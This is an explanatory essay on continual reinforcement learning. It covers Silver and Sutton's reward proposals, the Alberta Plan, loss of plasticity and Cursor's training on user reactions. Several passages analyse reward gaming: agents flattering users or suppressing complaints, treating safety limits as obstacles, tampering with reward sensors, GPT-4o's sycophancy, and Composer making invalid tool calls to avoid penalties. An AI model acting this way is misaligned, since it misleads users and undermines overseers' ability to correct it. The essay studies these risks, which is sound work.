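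A grounded reward can still be a poor guide to what the user wants. The person who ate the cake may praise it just to be polite. A tutor rewarded for exam results could drill a student on exam questions and raise the marks of someone who still can't hold a conversation in Spanish. This would be specification gaming, in which a learner gets a high reward in a way the designer did not want. Silver and Sutton's list of signals from the world includes profit, likes and power alongside accuracy and health metrics. A social media feed that learns from likes therefore has a grounded reward, and many of its users complain about the result.

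Some of the signals would also be hard to learn from. The level of carbon dioxide in the air depends on the whole world economy and varies with the seasons, so one agent could hardly tell whether its own actions had changed it. A materials simulator avoids this problem because it can return a separate measurement for each design. But the measurement is only as accurate as the simulator's physics, and an agent that searches hard enough for high scores may find designs that score well because of errors in that physics.

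### Is a single reward enough?

An agent could pursue just one of these signals. Silver and Sutton cite their 2021 paper with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, *Reward is enough*, which hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. Even one simple reward might be enough, because achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills. For example, an agent whose only reward was a bakery's profit would have to learn about recipes, prices, customers' tastes and employment law.

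The claim depends on the agent being very good at maximising reward. In Singh's own grid experiments, the limited learners did better with a small added penalty for thirst than with a reward based on hunger alone.

The hypothesis is also about ability, and an able agent may not be helpful. The bakery agent might discover that it could raise profits by underpaying its staff. Silver and Sutton agree that one fixed signal does not seem to be enough for a general-purpose assistant, which has to do what its user wants. They therefore sketch a reward function that the user can change, and add that other approaches may be possible.

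### The two-level reward scheme, step by step

The reward function in this sketch is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. The network might compute that number from heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, or return exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton describe optimisation on two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises the reward that the network gives. At the top level, the scheme uses the user's feedback, such as a satisfaction rating, to adjust the network so that the feedback improves.

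A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three signals:

reward = w₁ × heart-rate improvement + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps

The agent chooses between two plans. Plan A is a long walk late at night, which produces many steps but ruins the user's sleep. Plan B is moderate exercise during the day. The weights start at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then change to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 after the user complains of exhaustion.

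| Plan | Heart-rate improvement | Sleep | Steps | Reward before complaint | Reward after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: night walks | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| B: moderate exercise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the first weights, plan A earns 0.04 − 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.54, so the agent sends the user out for a walk at night. With the new weights, plan A earns only 0.06 − 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.01, and the agent switches to plan B without being told to. The scheme is attractive because a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of learning.

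But the correction comes only after the user has lost sleep, noticed it, connected it with the agent's advice and complained. One complaint may not be enough. If each complaint moved the weights a tenth of the way from the old set to the new one, plan A would still earn 0.33 after four complaints, and the agent would keep recommending it until the fifth.

The agent may also be slow to respond once the weights have changed. Suppose it chooses by stored estimates of value and has learned that a night walk is worth 0.54. If each further walk closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the new reward of 0.01, the estimate will take six more walks to fall below 0.30. An agent with a good world model could switch immediately, because it could predict how each plan would affect the three signals and apply the new weights to those predictions.

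The example is also easier than real life, because it assumes that the feedback changes the right weights. A satisfaction rating of two out of five shows that something is wrong, but not that sleep is the cause. To work that out, the network would need ratings from weeks with different plans, or an explanation from the user. The signals may also miss some harms entirely. If the night walks were slowly damaging the user's knees, no choice of the three weights would make the reward reflect it. The network could take account of the damage only after the user mentioned the pain or somebody added another signal.

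### What would take the place of food and pain

In this scheme, human feedback can raise or lower the importance of heart rate and sleep, even though these signals come from a body and so seem the natural counterparts of an animal's innate reinforcers. In another footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one may also view human feedback as "a singular reward function forming the agent's overall objective". The agent would maximise this objective by building and maximising a second reward function made from the other signals. On this reading, the user's satisfaction plays the role that sweetness and pain play for a rat. The bodily signals are more like the sight of a fruit, which has value only as long as it leads to something sweet.

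The arrangement also resembles Singh and colleagues' formula, with user feedback in place of fitness. This partly answers how to define fitness for something like a medical assistant, since the designer can leave that to the user. But Singh and colleagues could discard bad reward functions in simulation, while a personal assistant would have to improve its reward function during a single life with a real user, who would be affected by its errors.

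The agents on the grid could also influence their fitness only by eating. An assistant that talks to its user can influence the user's feedback in many ways, including some that are unrelated to good advice. If its overall objective is the user's satisfaction, it could learn to flatter the user or set easy targets. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025 with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

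This problem could arise even if the two levels were kept apart, with separate software adjusting the reward function and the agent pursuing only the reward, not satisfaction. In the fitness example, a complaint that changes the weights reduces the agent's maximum reward from 0.54 to 0.30 an evening. If the agent learns over a long enough stream to connect the complaint with the loss, it has an incentive of 0.24 an evening to keep the user from complaining. It might do this by recommending something better, but it would earn more by reassuring the user that tiredness is normal. Byrnes's case against the proposal is based on difficulties like these.

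Such an agent would not necessarily manipulate anyone. It might not plan far enough ahead, and its designers could also train it on other rewards, such as one for honesty. But Silver and Sutton describe the scheme in only a few paragraphs and do not discuss how an agent might influence its own feedback.

### The risks and benefits that the authors see

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to step in, so they require more trust. They may also be harder to interpret as they move away from human data and ways of thinking. Silver and Sutton expect some agents to find more efficient forms of thought than human language, which would make it harder for people to check an agent's reasoning by reading it. They also mention job losses and misuse.

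They set three possible safety benefits against these risks, starting with adaptation. A fixed system can become unsuited to a world that has changed since its training, while an agent that keeps learning could adjust to a pandemic or find a way around broken hardware. It could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people, and stop. The claim about adapting to change is convincing, and a coding model that keeps calling a function that no longer exists is an everyday example of the problem. Whether the agent would stop upsetting people depends on its reward. If the reward falls when people complain, the agent does just as well if they stay upset but stop complaining. The ability to get around obstacles is also a risk, because an agent may treat a safety limit that prevents it from earning reward much like a fault.

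People could also correct a bad reward function a little at a time. Silver and Sutton suggest that if an AI began turning everything into paperclips, as in Nick Bostrom's example, signs of human concern could change its reward function long before the Earth's resources ran out. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, but warn that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The argument works best for harm that is gradual, easy to notice and reversible, such as a few bad nights of sleep. It is much weaker for a drug overdose, or for an agent that can prevent the correction.

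Their last point is that physical experience takes time. Even if an AI system designs a drug, the trials cannot finish overnight, and this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. That seems right for drugs. The limit is much weaker in mathematics and programming, where an agent can test ideas without waiting for anything in the physical world, as AlphaProof did with its 100 million proofs. It would also do little to slow an agent that gets its experience in a simulator.

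### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this kind of learning at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Kahn (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. It was the largest seed round, a start-up's first large investment, that any European company had raised. In September, Ineffable confirmed that it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning, as he did for AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

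Silver wants to build what he calls a superlearner, a system that discovers all its knowledge from its own experience. In a statement published by the chip maker NVIDIA, he said that researchers had largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans already know, and that the harder problem was building systems that discover new knowledge. Engineers from NVIDIA and Silver's company are working on the computing infrastructure for this, because a system that generates its own training data while it learns puts different demands on hardware than pretraining does. In June, Silver's company also chose Google Cloud to supply computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

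The superlearner will apparently get its early experience in simulations. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describes an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", and NVIDIA writes of models that learn "through simulation and experience". The company has also advertised for engineers to work on "simulated universes", according to the Fast AI Jobs listing *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. These sources describe a plan and include no results, and two of them come from companies with a stake in its success.

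The plan and the essay treat human knowledge differently. Silver and Sutton wanted to combine the broad abilities of language models with learning from experience, and their agents could still use a language model to reason. Sequoia promises no pretraining and no imitation. AlphaProof began with human proofs, so it is weaker support for the company than for the essay. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program that Silver worked on, is a closer precedent. It mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and found strategies that changed how people play. But the rules of a board game are short and exact, and winning is an obvious reward. For a simulated universe to teach an agent about medicine, people would have to build a lot of medical knowledge into it, and Sutton's own research programme excludes simulators that people build.

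It is also unclear what will reward the superlearner. In a simulation, someone has to write the reward into the program. Unless the company eventually connects its agents to the real world, their rewards will be grounded only in a world the company built.

### The five features in an experiential agent

An agent built to the essay's plan would only partly share the first feature of the animal arrangement. Its designers would decide before release how user feedback changes the reward function, much as evolution made sweetness rewarding. But the user would choose the particular goals later, and the weight of each signal could keep changing for as long as the agent was in use.

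The second feature is central to the proposal. Rewards would keep arriving and the agent would keep learning from them, although under the footnote on adaptation a designer could do this without ever changing the weights. The agent would also have the third feature, since its rewards would come from consequences, but those consequences would mostly happen to someone else. A rat that eats something poisonous feels ill itself, while a health agent that gives bad advice finds out from its user's watch or the user's reports.

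The agent would come closer to animals on the fourth feature than any of the simulations do. The essay lists more than twenty kinds of signal, and a neural network could give sleep more weight when the user was short of it, as Keramati and Gutkin's rule gives water more weight when an animal is thirsty. The scheme has no built-in set points, so the network would do this only if it learned to from feedback.

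Silver and Sutton's agent would resemble animals least in the fifth feature, a reward system that the learner cannot rewrite. Its reward function is meant to change in response to its user, and the agent would ordinarily talk to that user. It could therefore affect its future rewards through what it said, even if the designers kept it from changing the code.

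## Sutton's programme for agents that never stop learning

Silver and Sutton describe agents that learn for years, but they say little about how a neural network could do this. Sutton has worked on that problem separately and for longer. In 2022, he and two colleagues at the University of Alberta published a research plan for it. He has since presented a design he calls OaK, and in July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue it.

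### A life without a training phase

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps towards an agent with one continuous life. The agent learns only from the actions it takes and the observations and rewards it receives. The plan's main rule is "temporal uniformity", under which the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike, with no special training period. If the agent learns or plans at all, it does so at every step. A frozen language model is an extreme violation of this rule, because its weights change only during training.

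The agent has four parts that all keep learning: perception, a policy, a value function and a world model. Perception turns the stream of observations into a summary of the current situation, and the policy chooses the action. Planning with the world model runs in the background, so the agent can react quickly and improve its policy later.

Several of the steps also do without the discount factor γ, which was so awkward to choose for a health adviser. The agent instead keeps a running estimate of its average reward per step and subtracts it from each reward:

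error = r − average r + V(next) − V(now)

If the agent has been averaging a reward of 2 per step, a reward of 3 counts as +1 and a reward of 1 counts as −1. Delayed rewards are not discounted, so a one-off gain in 180 days counts as much as the same gain tomorrow.

### The big world argument

Javed and Sutton base their case for agents that never stop learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed points out that the two largest AI systems in the world could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

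Suppose an agent can represent only straight lines, and its world is the curve y = x². Near x = 1, the best line is y = 2x − 1. If the agent stops learning there and moves to x = 5, its line predicts 9 where the true value is 25. It needs a new line even though the curve has never changed.

Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an everyday version of the argument in *Richard Sutton* (2025). People become useful in a job by learning about their own small part of the world, such as what a particular client likes, and nobody could have taught them all of it in advance.

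Javed's interviewers pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators and then adjust their systems for real roads. He replied that engineers had to build those simulators, find out where they were wrong and fix them, probably several times. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator, a world model, and correct it from experience. Silver's company, with its simulated universes, is apparently taking the approach that Sutton, his former supervisor, rejects.

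*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds, roughly, that large models converge on the same picture of reality as they learn from larger and more varied datasets. If that is right, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds might cope with the real one straight away. Javed and Sutton don't expect faster computers to close the gap between an agent's capacity and the world's complexity, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model.

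The big world argument is a good reason to think that no agent will ever know everything it needs, but the missing knowledge may not have to go into the weights. A client's preferences would fit in a file of notes that a frozen model reads before each conversation. Sutton answers that a language model formed a great many new concepts during training, all through changes to its weights, and that an agent should be able to keep doing this. That seems right for a new skill, which is hard to write down, but it isn't much of a reason to store in the weights the fact that a client hates phone calls.

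### Why ordinary networks stop learning

Leaving a network's training switched on, the obvious way to build such an agent, causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge because the same weights serve many purposes. The network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things.

The main evidence on plasticity comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote. The team turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, by going through 1,200 training images 250 times. It then classified 200 new images before moving on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse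 at learning.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would score 50%. A linear network, which has no hidden layers, also scored about 77%, so by the end the deep network gained almost nothing from its depth. The size of each weight update affected when the decline began, but none of the settings prevented it. With the largest of the three main settings, the deep network did best on the first two tasks but ended up below the linear network.

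In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the continually trained network did better. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

The third experiment is the closest to lifelong reward. A simulated ant-like robot earned reward for moving forwards efficiently. It learned through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. The reward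 function was the same throughout, so keeping a reward in place does not guarantee that an agent will keep learning.

Many units in the failing networks had gone dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input, and others had become near-copies of one another. In the ant experiments, the weights also kept growing. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

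These networks were small by current standards. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have required many training runs that cost millions of dollars each. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the largest networks lost the least plasticity, though they still lost some. A large language model might keep its plasticity longer, but this experiment can't show how much longer.

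Later research has offered competing explanations for the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that attribute it to the curvature of the error, meaning how sharply the error bends as the weights change, or to what one of them calls spectral collapse. It also cites a remedy that limits "churn", the unintended changes in a network's outputs for other data when it trains on a new batch. In the 2026 interview, Javed still described continual learning in deep networks as an unsolved algorithmic problem.

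### Continual backpropagation, step by step

Backpropagation is the usual method of working out how each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust it. A network starts with random weights, and that initial variety gives it many different units to build on. Dohare and colleagues think that long training uses the variety up. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some back. After each ordinary update, it does the following:

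1. It updates a usefulness score for every hidden unit. The new score is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the unit's current contribution, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It sets aside the units that are too young to judge. In the experiment with up to 100 classes, a unit was safe for its first 1,000 updates.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count. With 512 units and a rate of 0.00001, the count grows by about 0.005 per update, so it reaches 1 after roughly 200 updates.
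4. When the count passes 1, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

Suppose a unit has an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4. Its contribution is 0.5 × (|0.2| + |−0.4|) = 0.3, and its score settles at 0.3 if the output and weights stay the same. If the output then drops to zero, the score falls to about 0.11 after 100 updates, and the unit becomes a candidate for replacement.

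Continual backpropagation did best on the photograph pairs, and it removed the loss of plasticity entirely in the experiment with 100 classes. For the ant robot, the researchers combined it with L2 regularisation, an older technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, because the results otherwise depended too much on the settings. With this combination, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps when the friction was constant.

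But L2 regularisation alone also worked well on the photographs, where the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that only methods that keep injecting variety maintain plasticity indefinitely, since L2 regularisation adds no randomness. The ant experiments support the new algorithm better, because there L2 regularisation alone kept the weights so small that the robot could not settle on good behaviour.

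The algorithm also has a weakness when used in a long-lived agent, because its usefulness score mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. A unit that matters only in a rare emergency would score as useless the rest of the time, and the algorithm might replace it. The experiments could not reveal this problem. The photograph tasks never returned to earlier pairs, and in the other image experiment the network kept training on the old classes, because the researchers wanted to study plasticity rather than forgetting.

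### A separate learning speed for every weight

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His cure combines the replacement of units with a separate step size, or learning rate, for every weight. Sutton and colleagues give the rule for the simplest case, a learner that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − output) × input

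Suppose such a learner predicts how long a journey takes. One input is 1 for every journey, and its weight is 1 hour. The other input is 1 only when it snows, and its weight is still 0. On the first snowy day the journey takes 3 hours, so the error is 2 hours. The step sizes below all lead to the same new prediction for snowy days, but they worsen the prediction for dry days by very different amounts.

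| Step sizes (every journey, snow) | New weights | Prediction with snow | Prediction without snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 0.02 and 0.48 | 1.04 and 0.96 | 2.0 hours | 1.04 hours |

After one snowy day, a learner with equal step sizes forgets how long a dry journey takes, while a learner with separate step sizes hardly forgets at all.

The agent has to find the right step sizes itself. A method Sutton published in 1992 raises a weight's step size when successive corrections point the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. Over several winters, snowy days would push the first weight up and dry days would push it down, so its step size would shrink. But on the first snowy day the agent has no such history, so it can't yet identify which weight to protect.

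This is probably why Javed doubts that anyone could simply continue training an existing language model with these methods. He would train a new model from the start, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else. It's also hard to take "totally curable" literally if the world really is too big for any network, because an agent that can't hold everything has to forget something. At best, it can forget what it won't need.

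### OaK and Oak Lab

OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door and opening it. According to *The OaK Architecture* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2025), every component would learn continually, every weight would have its own step size, and the agent would keep creating new abstractions.

A household robot, for example, could first form a feature, which is a pattern it can detect, such as an open door. It then sets itself the subtask of getting the door open, with a bonus for succeeding added to the ordinary rewards it receives along the way. If each move brings a reward of −1 and the bonus is 5, opening the door is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than five moves. By practising, the robot learns an option for the subtask, and then a model of where the option leads and how much reward it brings.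 It can then plan in larger units, such as "open the door, then go to the charger", instead of single movements. OaK would also replace options that never prove useful.

The subtasks resemble secondary reinforcers. The agent acquires them during its life, they guide its learning, and it drops them when they stop being useful. But the agent invents its subtasks, whereas an animal's secondary reinforcers come from associations with events.

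No complete OaK agent seems to exist yet. The blogger galtay, who summarised one of Sutton's talks on it, thought Sutton sounded excited about ideas he had not fully worked out, and Sutton speaks of having "a vision and inklings". Experiments have shown that small networks lose plasticity and that continual backpropagation can prevent this loss in them. The aims not yet achieved include learned step sizes across a large deep network, a solution to forgetting, and an agent that builds its own abstractions and plans with them. Sutton hopes to combine learned step sizes and new units within a couple of years.

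He and Javed founded Oak Lab to do this. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they left Keen Technologies, video game programmer John Carmack's AI firm, to start it. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the lab is in Toronto. Their goal is a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, because just storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He also expects such agents to perform worse than existing models at first, and thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

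### What would reward the agent?

All these methods take the reward as given. Sutton and colleagues define it as a single number that reaches the agent from its environment at every step, and do not discuss what should produce that number. When Patel asked what the reward would be for a general agent, Sutton answered that "the reward function is arbitrary". He said that in chess it is winning, for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He thought the reward should also include a component for improving one's understanding of the environment.

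This is reasonable as science, because a good account of learning should work for any reward, just as the same kind of brain tissue can learn to find nuts or to avoid snakes. But the programme specifies only how an agent could learn for life, not what it would learn to want. An agent with perfect plasticity and a badly chosen reward would keep getting better at the wrong thing.

The suggested component for understanding also needs more thought than it got in the interview. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, an innate liking for opening boxes helped agents prepare for food that came later. But a health adviser with an innate liking for knowledge might recommend a strange diet to its user because it would learn more from the result than from a sensible one. Someone would have to decide how to weigh understanding against the user's comfort.

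Patel suggested that people could give AI systems good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, much as parents try to do for children. Sutton asked whether there are any values on which everyone can agree. He put more weight on change being voluntary rather than imposed. That is a view about how society should change, and it would be hard to turn into a numerical reward at every step.

### A copy that learns from its own user

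Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" about what the model should learn. Companies that already update models from use, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, pool data from many people and make one shared change. In a batch of 100,000 equally weighted examples, his would make up 0.001% of the total.

He compares this to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to again by watching their feet. Data from thousands of other walkers would not have taught them this, because almost all of those walkers rely on the sense these people have lost.

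Averaging over a large batch also limits forgetting, because an update from a single example tends to damage what a network already knows. Personal copies therefore depend on preventing forgetting some other way, which Sutton and Javed have yet to show they can do. Personal copies would also remove a safeguard. If one person rewards a shared model for agreeing with everything, the other 99,999 users can outweigh them, but a personal copy learns only from that person.

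Sutton expects the copies to share what they learn. He told Patel that every child has to start again, while one could copy a digital agent and let the copy continue from where the original had got to. He also sees a danger in merging copies that have learned separately, because the incoming knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that change the agent receiving it. He is concerned about the agent's own integrity, but the same problem would worry anyone who relied on the agent.

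### Sutton and Karpathy on what an agent should start with

Even if agents can pass on what they know, the first one has no other agent to learn from. Patel proposed starting with a language model, which already has a rough idea of how to approach most problems, and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton rejected this, mainly because imitation involves no goal. A language model learns what a person would say next. He argued that nothing in this process makes one answer right and another wrong, so there is no truth for the model's prior knowledge to be about. He also argued that the model makes no real predictions about the world, because it doesn't change when a user replies unexpectedly.

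He added that animals don't learn by imitation either. No one shows an infant how to move its muscles. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he pointed out that a child who hears the word "Paris" still has to discover the movements that produce the sound. He also argued from history that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and moved on to more general methods, but they became attached to the knowledge and others overtook them.

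Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. He argued that animals start life with a great deal already built in by evolution. Nobody can rerun evolution for an AI, but pretraining may serve as a rough substitute. He described the result as more like a ghost than an animal, because it imitates the people who wrote its training text.

Pecking chicks support Karpathy's premise, and so do Ackley and Littman's later agents, which no longer had to learn to approach food. Sutton is right that trial and error matters a great deal to animals, but what they inherit makes it much easier.

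Sutton's argument about goals is strong against pretraining alone but much weaker against pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, because the reward then supplies the standard of right and wrong that he says is missing. Patel made this point by citing the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, while an agent has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it. His answer limits what the example proves, but it doesn't show that a pretrained model would be a bad starting point.

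The historical argument has good examples on both sides. AlphaZero did better than AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, but AlphaProof began with human proofs. Sutton softened his position in the later interview, saying that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed went further, saying that people can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether existing language models are a useful start, and only a working OaK agent could do much to settle it.

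### Could pretraining supply innate goals?

Karpathy's comparison with evolution treats two kinds of inheritance as one. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited an action network, which held their first habits, and an evaluation network, which held their lifelong goals. Pretraining resembles inheriting the action network, because it gives a model much knowledge and many habits, including the habit of writing as a considerate person would. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of pain can predict what someone in pain will say, but that reading doesn't make any later event punishing for the model.

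The difference matters when an agent keeps learning, because its pretrained honesty could be as fragile as the inborn habits that shielded bad goals in Ackley and Littman's simulation. If the agent's lifelong reward were slightly higher for flattery than for honesty, it would start out honest and gradually become less so.

Still, developers can use pretraining to build a goal. They could freeze a language model that understands descriptions of harm and use it in place of the evaluation network, to score the consequences of another agent's actions. This would draw on far more human knowledge than a formula based on heart rate and sleep, and the reward would be grounded as long as the model scored what had actually happened. But the developers would have to choose what the model scored and keep the agent from influencing it, so people would still supply the goal, using knowledge from pretraining.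 The frozen model would also go out of date, as the big world argument predicts for anything that stops learning.

### The five features in Sutton's programme

Sutton's programme has no counterpart to evolution, so an OaK agent would have the first feature, reinforcers that an outside process sets before life begins, only if its designers provided it. The programme requires a source of reward but does not specify who or what should choose it.

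The programme is devoted to the second feature, lifelong learning from reward. It goes further than Silver and Sutton's essay because Sutton and Javed insist that the weights must change. So far, though, the evidence that a network can keep learning this way indefinitely comes from small image classifiers and a simulated ant.

The third feature depends on the choice of reward. A reward can come from the agent's environment and still measure only someone's opinion, rather than the consequences of the agent's actions.

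The fourth feature is having many separate reinforcers that vary with the state of the body. Here the agent would be less like an animal than the health adviser in Silver and Sutton's essay, because the agent receives a single number as its reward. Designers could compute that number from many signals and make it depend on the agent's battery or temperature, but the plan doesn't require this. The many subtasks in OaK don't provide this feature either, because the agent makes and discards them itself.

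In the Alberta Plan's diagram of the agent, the reward comes from outside the agent, so learning cannot change it and the fifth feature holds by definition. But a real agent's reward would come from sensors and software in the world it acts on. The better the agent understood that world, the more ways it might find to tamper with them.

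## Two products trained on their users' reactions: Cursor and GPT-4o

Sutton and Javed's lifelong learner does not exist yet, but some companies already train models on how people react to them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, releases new versions of two of its models several times a day, each trained on users' reactions to the version before. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and withdrew it within days because the model had started to flatter people.

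### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab is the Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day across all users, and the user can accept its suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) gives an example of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing.

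If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it therefore gives a positive average reward only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15. With a 10% chance, the average is −0.15, so the model does better by staying silent. Cursor could move the threshold by changing the rewards. For example, 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one would put it at 50%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

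Nobody tells the model what p is. It chooses partly at random, and training makes the choices that earned a positive reward more likely in similar situations and the others less likely. This method, called policy gradient, needs data from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had been accepting 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. The model had mostly learned to hold back suggestions that people would have rejected. That helps anyone trying to concentrate, but Jain gives no evidence that the accepted code got better.

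Turning a user's behaviour into a reward also takes some guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns in a similar way. The system counts a press of the Tab key as acceptance, and any other edit, or ten seconds without a Tab press, as rejection. It therefore records a rejection when a programmer takes eleven seconds to agree with a suggestion, and an acceptance even if the programmer deletes the suggested code a minute after pressing Tab.

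### Composer and the code that users keep

Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor starts with a pretrained model and trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Composer 2, for example, began as Kimi K2.5, an existing open model, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*. This is roughly the route that Patel proposed to Sutton, in which a language model supplies the starting knowledge and experience improves it.

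A simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer quite well, but it is much harder to reproduce the programmer. Cursor therefore added training on real use, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from people's work with the current version.
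2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights.
4. It runs a set of tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse at anything important.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Cursor compared versions of its Composer 1.5 in a live test. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Cursor reported them without sample sizes or margins of error. But a cycle lasts only five hours, so the gains could add up quickly if they continued.

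Neither model gives a user an agent that learns from its own lifetime of experience. The rewards are so noisy that Composer needs large batches of data to make progress, and Tab handles roughly 33 million requests in two hours. A programmer who rejects the same bad suggestion six times in a morning has almost no effect on that afternoon's version, which has changed mainly because of other users' reactions.

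The rewards also cover only a short period. Jain's formula for Tab counts only the reward for the current suggestion, as if the discount factor γ were 0. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours to judge a complete result. They are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would bring the product closer to Silver and Sutton's single stream of experience, though many employees would still share each stream.

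### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer has to call tools, for instance to open a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and an attempt with valid calls at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time. The attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so an invalid call, which earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

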